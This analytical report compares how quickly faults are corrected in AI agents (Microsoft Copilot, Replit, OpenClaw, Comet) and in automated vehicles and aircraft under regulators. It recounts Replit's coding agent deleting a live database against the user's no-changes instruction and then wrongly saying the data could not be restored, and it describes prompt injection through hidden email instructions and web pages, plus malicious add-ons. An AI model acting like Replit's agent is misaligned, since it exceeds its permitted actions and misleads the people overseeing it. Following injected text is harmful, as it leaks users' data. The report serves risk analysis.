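### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions for Microsoft Copilot. Copilot could then collect sensitive information from the files and messages that the employee was allowed to open, even if the employee didn't click on anything (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

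Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which tried to fix it in April and discovered related problems in May. Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

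Aim sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but Microsoft also classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said the flaw hadn't affected any customers. Windows Central reported that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Central fixes are an advantage of built-in agents, even when they arrive late.

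The underlying weakness extends beyond office suites, because an agent reads its owner's instructions and strangers' text together and can mistake one for the other. Goldman reported that Gruss was concerned that Salesforce's agents and tools that connect AI to other programs might have the same problem. The Index records similar flaws in two standalone agents, Comet and Opera Neon, which could take instructions from a web page. Whether an agent is built in or standalone has more effect on how much information it can reach once hijacked than on whether it can be hijacked.

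A second Copilot fault became public in February 2026. Companies can label an email confidential to keep Copilot from processing it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that a coding error let Copilot Chat use labeled emails from the Sent and Drafts folders anyway. Those folders can contain whole conversations, including messages from other people.

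Customers discovered the problem on 21 January, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. Microsoft began a staged fix on 10 February, which took longer to reach everyone. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, the bug may have affected emails from before 20 February. It was unclear when the problem had started, so the period of exposure could be much longer than a month.

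According to DIGIT, Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see. That may well be true, since the company said the user had written the emails. But the label was also supposed to control what the AI could process. For example, a lawyer may be allowed to read a draft settlement that the client forbids anyone to put into an AI system.

The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes the result as "privacy breaches." An AI system generated that summary, so it isn't independent confirmation that anyone was harmed. The entry is dated 18 February, four weeks after customers noticed the fault.

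In both cases Copilot had access to information it should not have used, or an outsider could have misused that access. The best-known incidents with standalone agents involve wrong actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message to the wrong person, but neither Copilot case did.

### A deleted database and an emptied inbox

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent's messages wrongly indicated that he couldn't restore the data, which he later recovered.

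Lemkin described the episode publicly as it happened. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He also announced that Replit had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Keeping the two apart is ordinary practice in software engineering, so reviewers could have identified the hazard before release without special knowledge of AI.

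Replit could respond quickly because it ran both the agent and the service that hosted the database. In that respect its agent resembles a built-in one, although customers buy it to write software for them. If Lemkin had connected a separate company's agent to his database, he would have needed one company to change the agent and another to restore the data.

OpenClaw is a clearer example of a standalone agent. It runs on the user's own computer, and the user decides which accounts to connect. Summer Yue therefore had to notice and stop the deletions in her inbox herself. The developers of an open-source program can publish a corrected version, but somebody has to install it on each computer.

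Users can also extend OpenClaw with skills, which are add-ons written by other people. Staufer and colleagues cite a February 2026 article in The Decoder about malicious skills that used OpenClaw to deliver malware. Installing such a skill lets a stranger influence an agent that may already have access to the user's email and files. The maker of an office suite can remove a dangerous add-on from its store and from customers' accounts, but users of a self-hosted program have to do more of that work themselves.

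| Incident | Access the agent had | Who switched it on | Who found the fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot data flaw, 2025 | Files and messages open to the employee | Usually the employer | Aim Security | Microsoft fixed it for everyone in about five months |
| Copilot label bug, 2026 | Labeled emails in Sent and Drafts | Usually the employer | Customers | Microsoft began a staged fix after 20 days |
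| Replit database, 2025 | Live database | The user | The user | User recovered the data; Replit announced new safeguards within days |
| OpenClaw inbox, 2026 | The user's inbox | The user | The user | User stopped it at the computer; no maker could do so remotely |

The maker didn't find the fault first in any of these cases. The cases are otherwise difficult to compare. The Copilot faults could have affected a great many people, but nobody has confirmed a theft. The other two incidents destroyed data, at least temporarily, but each affected one user's project or inbox. A deletion is also obvious to its victim, while a company may never notice that someone has copied its files. The speed of Replit's response therefore doesn't show that makers of standalone agents generally correct faults faster.

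### How an agent gains access

A built-in agent can spread quickly because its maker already has customers and can turn the agent on by default, as Microsoft did with some of Copilot's email features. According to Microsoft's technology reference, a shared store has also offered Copilot agents inside Word and PowerPoint since July 2025, so an employee can come across one while writing a report.

Employees can build agents too. Those made in Copilot Chat can draw on meetings, calendars and shared mailboxes, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). The firm urged administrators to make sure these agents don't accidentally expose sensitive data. Colleagues can find an agent in the store once its creator has shared it with them.

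A built-in agent usually inherits the permissions of the person using it, so it can't open anything that person couldn't. But companies often set those permissions on the assumption that people would open only the few files they needed. A salary spreadsheet accidentally shared with the whole company might go unnoticed for years in an obscure folder. An agent that searches every available file could include the salaries in an answer within seconds.

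Default activation also increases the number of people a fault can affect. Suppose a fault exposes one in every 500 mailboxes an agent can reach. At a company with 5,000 employees, a built-in agent that is on for everyone would expose ten mailboxes. A standalone agent with the same fault, installed by only 2 percent of employees, would reach 100 mailboxes and probably expose none. The built-in agent would cause 50 times as many incidents on average, even though the risk to each user would be the same.

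Central control also has benefits. An administrator who learns of the fault can switch off the built-in agent for all 5,000 employees, but may not know who has connected a standalone agent to a work account. The company's security staff can also keep records of what a built-in agent does, whereas a standalone agent's records may be on an employee's laptop or another company's servers.

The user of a standalone agent normally grants access one account at a time and can refuse each request. This protects people who connect only what a task requires, but it does little for someone who wants help with everything and connects their email, calendar, files and bank account. That person's agent could then reach more than Copilot, which mostly works within one employer's systems. As with other approvals, people may also become less careful as they approve more requests.

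Standalone agents now appeal to more than enthusiasts. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). OpenAI launched its dots for higher-paying customers in September and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Both companies can promote an agent to people who already use their other products, so their agents have some of the reach of an office suite.

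Some of the ten million account holders will have tried Muse only once, and others may have connected nothing important, so the total isn't a count of people with an agent in their inbox. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need to know how many tasks the agents performed and what access they had for each one.

Incidents are also more likely to be reported when they involve famous products or well-connected people. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot, one of the most widely used AI assistants. Few people are likely to spend that long on an obscure scheduling agent. Lemkin and Yue could each tell a large professional audience what had happened. An office worker whose agent deletes a folder will more likely call the help desk, and people outside the company may never hear about it.

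## How long regulators took to correct each kind of product

Replit changed its service within days because its chief executive decided to. When a maker is less willing, a regulator or a court has to force the correction, and enforcement records give the dates. Correction involves both stopping the product from doing more harm and fixing it, which can happen years apart. California stopped Cruise's driverless taxis 22 days after one of them dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA never stopped Tesla's Autopilot, so owners kept using it during the 28 months the agency took to obtain a recall.

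### The intervals

| Case | Route | Clock starts | Binding remedy | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Familiar | First crash, 29 October 2018 | US grounding, 13 March 2019 | 135 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Familiar | Second crash, 10 March 2019 | US grounding, 13 March 2019 | 3 |
| Tesla Autopilot | Familiar | Investigation opened, 13 August 2021 | Recall filed, 12 December 2023 | 851 |
| Xiaomi SU7, China | Familiar | Fatal crash, 29 March 2025 | Recall, 19 September 2025 | 174 |
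| Automated share trading | No single product | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | Trading pauses approved, 10 June 2010 | 35 |
| Cruise driverless taxi | Novel | Crash, 2 October 2023 | Permits suspended, 24 October 2023 | 22 |
| Cruise driverless taxi | Novel | Crash, 2 October 2023 | Software recall filed, 7 November 2023 | 36 |

Regulators took an average of 387 days to correct the three familiar products, if the MAX is counted from its first crash, and 22 days for Cruise. The average for the familiar products depends on the starting dates. Counting the MAX from its second crash lowers it to 343 days. Counting Autopilot from May 2016, when a driver in Florida died while using it, raises it to about 1,030 days. NHTSA closed an investigation of that crash in January 2017 without finding a defect.

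The table has only one case of autonomy sold as a new kind of product, Cruise, and its cars were adapted Chevrolet Bolts that still had steering wheels. The table also leaves out cases with no remedy yet, such as the open investigations of Full Self-Driving, so a regulator that settled easy cases quickly and never finished the hard ones would look fast.

Most of the cases are American, partly because American agencies publish their files. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, complained that the EU has no central body to investigate crashes involving cars with assisted driving, and that manufacturers' reports of failures stay confidential. He runs the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for such a body.

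### Why the Autopilot recall took 28 months

Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla, reports that NHTSA began investigating Autopilot on 13 August 2021. The agency moved the case to its second stage on 8 June 2022, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024).

During its investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on, according to the agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, an object or a person in its path. Those collisions killed 14 people. Staff could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the 211 collisions, and in 59 of those 109 it was at least five seconds.

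The agency also asked other carmakers for data and tested their Level 2 systems. Without that comparison, Tesla could have argued that every driver-assistance system has inattentive users. NHTSA found that Tesla was an outlier because Autopilot combined a weak check on drivers' attention with loose limits on the conditions in which it would operate. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when the driver persisted, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering.

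The last year of crash data added little to the agency's findings. The detailed review covered 446 crashes up to August 2022, and staff then examined 510 more from the following twelve months and reached similar conclusions. Those twelve months included 68 more frontal collisions, four of them fatal. Staff needed some of that time to analyze the earlier crashes, and a recall in 2022 might not have prevented the later ones. But drivers remained at risk while the agency gathered more evidence for a case it had largely made.

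NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall 57 days later. Distributing the fix was easier because Tesla could send the update remotely. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied, or 98.8 percent.

That percentage is the share of cars that installed the update, and it is less clear whether the update solved the problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, including larger alerts on some models and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Another change addressed drivers who turned the wheel and unknowingly switched off automatic steering while the car kept its speed. It added a setting that made the same movement cancel cruise control too, so the car would slow down noticeably. In cars already on the road,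 the setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and the driver could turn it off again while driving.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had the update. Twenty crashes in about four months, among two million cars, don't prove that the remedy failed, and the agency asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without it. More worryingly, when NHTSA's own engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they couldn't find any difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began.

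Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address crashes under investigation, such as those on wet roads. Updates like these may fix a car just as well, but the maker has no legal duty to deliver them to every owner or to show that they work.

### One state agency, two speeds

California's DMV took action against both Cruise and Tesla. On the night of 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

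According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video that ended at the first stop. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended the permits 11 days later. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the department the full video.

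The California DMV did not have to prove a defect to suspend Cruise's driverless operations. Its order said that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and that this was an unreasonable risk until the department could decide. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force while it waited. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the department before its cars could drive without a human again, though it could still test them with a safety driver. This is Huber's screening applied after release. The company loses sales while the question remains open, so it has a reason to supply evidence quickly.

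The California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers by advertising with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." The department dates its accusations to November 2023, while Reuters' *Tesla avoids suspension by California regulator after corrective marketing changes* (2026) puts the first in 2022. An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. In December, the department chose a milder penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for a month (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla complied by 17 February 2026, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

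The department therefore took 22 days to stop a fleet of taxis and more than two years to get Tesla to change some advertising. Part of the difference is urgency, since one of the taxis had injured someone. In the advertising case, Tesla said that "not one single customer came forward," according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). But NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much, so the advertising also mattered for safety. The permit rules also let the department stop the taxis first and hold a hearing afterward, while Tesla got its hearing before any penalty.

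Tesla responded in January 2026 by ending sales of Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026) pointed out that this pushed owners toward Full Self-Driving, which Tesla was moving to a $99 monthly subscription. The dispute over customers overestimating Autopilot, a Level 2 system, thus ended with Tesla promoting a more capable Level 2 system that NHTSA was already investigating.

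### The 737 MAX: a fast grounding and slow reform

The FAA responded to the first 737 MAX crash within two weeks. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes an emergency directive that ordered US operators to adopt procedures for repeated nose-down commands. The FAA extended it to the worldwide fleet in December 2018. The directive left the airplane in service and made pilots responsible for containing the fault, which the second crash showed they couldn't be relied on to do.

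Even after the second crash, the FAA told foreign authorities that it expected to require design changes by April, while China, the EU and others grounded the airplane. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash. It had the legal power to ground the airplane after the first crash, 135 days earlier, so a lack of authority doesn't explain the delay. By March, a second, similar accident had made the evidence much stronger, and other countries had acted.

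The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA could take as long as it wanted to study the software and pilot training, and no passengers were at risk from MCAS in the meantime. By contrast, the public kept using Autopilot throughout the investigation.

Changing the certification system has taken far longer. A December 2020 law required aircraft manufacturers to have formal safety management systems and prohibited undue pressure on employees who do certification work for the FAA. It also led to a review of the rule on changed products, under which the FAA had approved the MAX. The FAA set up an advisory committee for the review in April 2024, more than three years after the law passed. FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) made 14 recommendations, mostly written by industry members. The agency asked for more detail in July 2025, and on 8 July 2026 the committee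 delivered 28 more recommendations in FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

Many of the committee's recommendations are definitions that manufacturers and regulators would have to apply. The committee wants a clear meaning for "assumptions used for certification," the part of the review trigger most relevant to automation. It also wants repeated checks of whether a company has found every area that a change affects. To decide whether an aircraft needs a completely new certificate, the FAA would compare it with a "reference type design," a term meant to settle which version is used for comparison. But under the 2024 report's proposals, a company could in some cases add another reference design to the same certificate, and products already approved or in development would get relief.

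Foreign and US regulators on a parallel working group objected that one of the first definitions was complex and imprecise, and could lead to fewer changes counting as significant. The committee then simplified it. Such arguments are a reasonable use of time, because a badly written definition could miss another system like MCAS or discourage useful safety upgrades. Still, the committee was settling definitions almost eight years after the first crash, and its advice doesn't bind anyone until the FAA adopts it.

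In June 2026 the FAA separately proposed to modernize its standards for large airplanes. The agency calls the proposal "both deregulatory and relieving" because it would reduce the need for exemptions and special conditions, and expects it to maintain or improve safety. Seven years after the crashes, regulators were trying to make certification cheaper and faster, as Congress had tried to do before the crashes.

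### Acting before knowing the cause

The SEC approved trading pauses 35 days after the flash crash, more than three months before it published an explanation of the crash. If a share's price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, exchanges had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The rule first covered S&P 500 stocks. The SEC could act before it had explained the crash because a pause works in much the same way whether the cause is a clumsy selling program, a manipulator or a typing error.

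It was also a rough measure that regulators could revise. From April 2013, exchanges blocked trades outside price bands that move with the market, and paused trading if the price stayed at the edge of the band. But on 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in fewer than 500 securities, most of them funds that trade like shares. Traders had trouble valuing a fund when they couldn't trade some of the shares it held, so the pauses sometimes hindered the orderly pricing they were meant to restore.

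China also acted in stages after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a highway in Anhui province on 29 March 2025, killing three students. The car's assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact. On 16 April, 18 days later, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising assisted driving as autonomous and to stop testing unfinished features on customers through software updates. The crash wasn't the only reason, since the ministry and the market regulator had issued a notice on assisted driving and updates a month before the crash.

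In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update to their highway assistance. The same month, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require driver monitoring and tests on tracks and roads. It planned to bring the standard into effect in 2027, at least 21 months after the crash. Restricting advertisements requires little engineering knowledge, while a standard has to specify what a car must do and how a laboratory can check it.

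### Orders against software agents

The best-known court order against a standalone agent came from a lawsuit Amazon filed against Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser agent that shopped on Amazon without identifying itself. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site, even where customers had given the agent permission. An appeals court put the order on hold about a week later.

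The dispute is about who may authorize an agent to enter a company's computers, so the case would not have corrected Comet if it had bought the wrong product or revealed a customer's address. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the law can deal with an unsafe agent, although it shows that a judge can restrict an agent within months when a large company brings the case.

Regulators acted faster under privacy law in the case of ChatGPT, which was then a chatbot that couldn't act in other software. On 20 March 2023, a bug exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after making changes. The same law would apply to an agent that mishandled personal data.

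The Italian order worked because one company ran the service and could switch it off for a whole country. No authority could have OpenClaw switched off that way, because it runs on its users' own computers.

### What made regulators fast

| | Power to stop use at once | Size of the fleet | Who ran it | Remote updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Yes | 950 cars | One company | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Fewer than 400 airplanes | Dozens of airlines | No |
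| Autopilot | No | About 2 million cars | Private owners | Yes |

Remote updates weren't enough to make correction fast. Tesla could have restricted Autopilot overnight, but NHTSA had no quick way to make it do so. The MAX was grounded within days of the second crash, even though Boeing couldn't fix it remotely. Updates shorten the time between deciding on a remedy and delivering it, which wasn't the main delay for Autopilot. They help more when the company agrees that there is a problem. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026, after Tesla had improved how the cars detect obstacles and camera blockages.

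It also helped that a single company operated the whole fleet. According to Chapman (2024), Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide after California acted, although the state had no power outside its borders. Telling two million Tesla owners to park their cars could not have had the same effect. A small fleet is also politically easier to stop because few people depend on it. As Huber observed, people object more when a regulator takes away something they already use.

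The effect of public alarm is harder to separate from that of the other factors. Union members and city leaders rallied outside Cruise's headquarters hours before the suspension, but the department had already been examining the crash for three weeks. Autopilot crashes were in the news for years without prompting a quick recall. Alarm probably speeds up an agency that already has the power to act, as it seems to have done with the MAX.

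Novelty by itself explains little about how quickly regulators acted. The MAX was a version of a 50-year-old airplane, yet the FAA grounded it faster than California suspended Cruise, counting from the last crash before each action. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, and Tesla runs the whole fleet of about 1,000 and can update it remotely, but NHTSA left the cars in service when it opened an audit on launch day. Novelty matters indirectly, because lawmakers are more willing to require a permit for a car without a driver than for one with an extra feature, and a regulator can then withdraw that permit.

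### What quick correction costs

Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required the company to pay $1.5 million over its crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The business was already losing a great deal of money, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. But a regulator that suspends a product for safety reasons may end it permanently, and passengers then return to human drivers. If Cruise's cars were safer than those drivers, more people could be injured.

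Regulators who act too early can also fix the wrong thing. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that braked unexpectedly with driver assistance on. It later closed the investigation because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers," but noted that this was not a finding that no defect exists. If the agency had forced an immediate change that made the cars less ready to brake, the change might have reduced the complaints but caused collisions with real obstacles.

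However, a regulator doesn't need certainty to justify a temporary stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feature either causes two deaths a month or prevents one, and the regulator doesn't know which. If the chance that it's dangerous is 60 percent, a six-month suspension would avoid 7.2 expected deaths and allow 2.4 that the feature would have prevented. At 20 percent, it would avoid 2.4 and allow 4.8, so it would be better to leave the feature on and keep investigating. Suspension is the better choice when the chance of danger is above one in three. California's permit rules allow the DMV to act on that sort of suspicion, but NHTSA needs a case it can win in court to force a recall on an unwilling carmaker.
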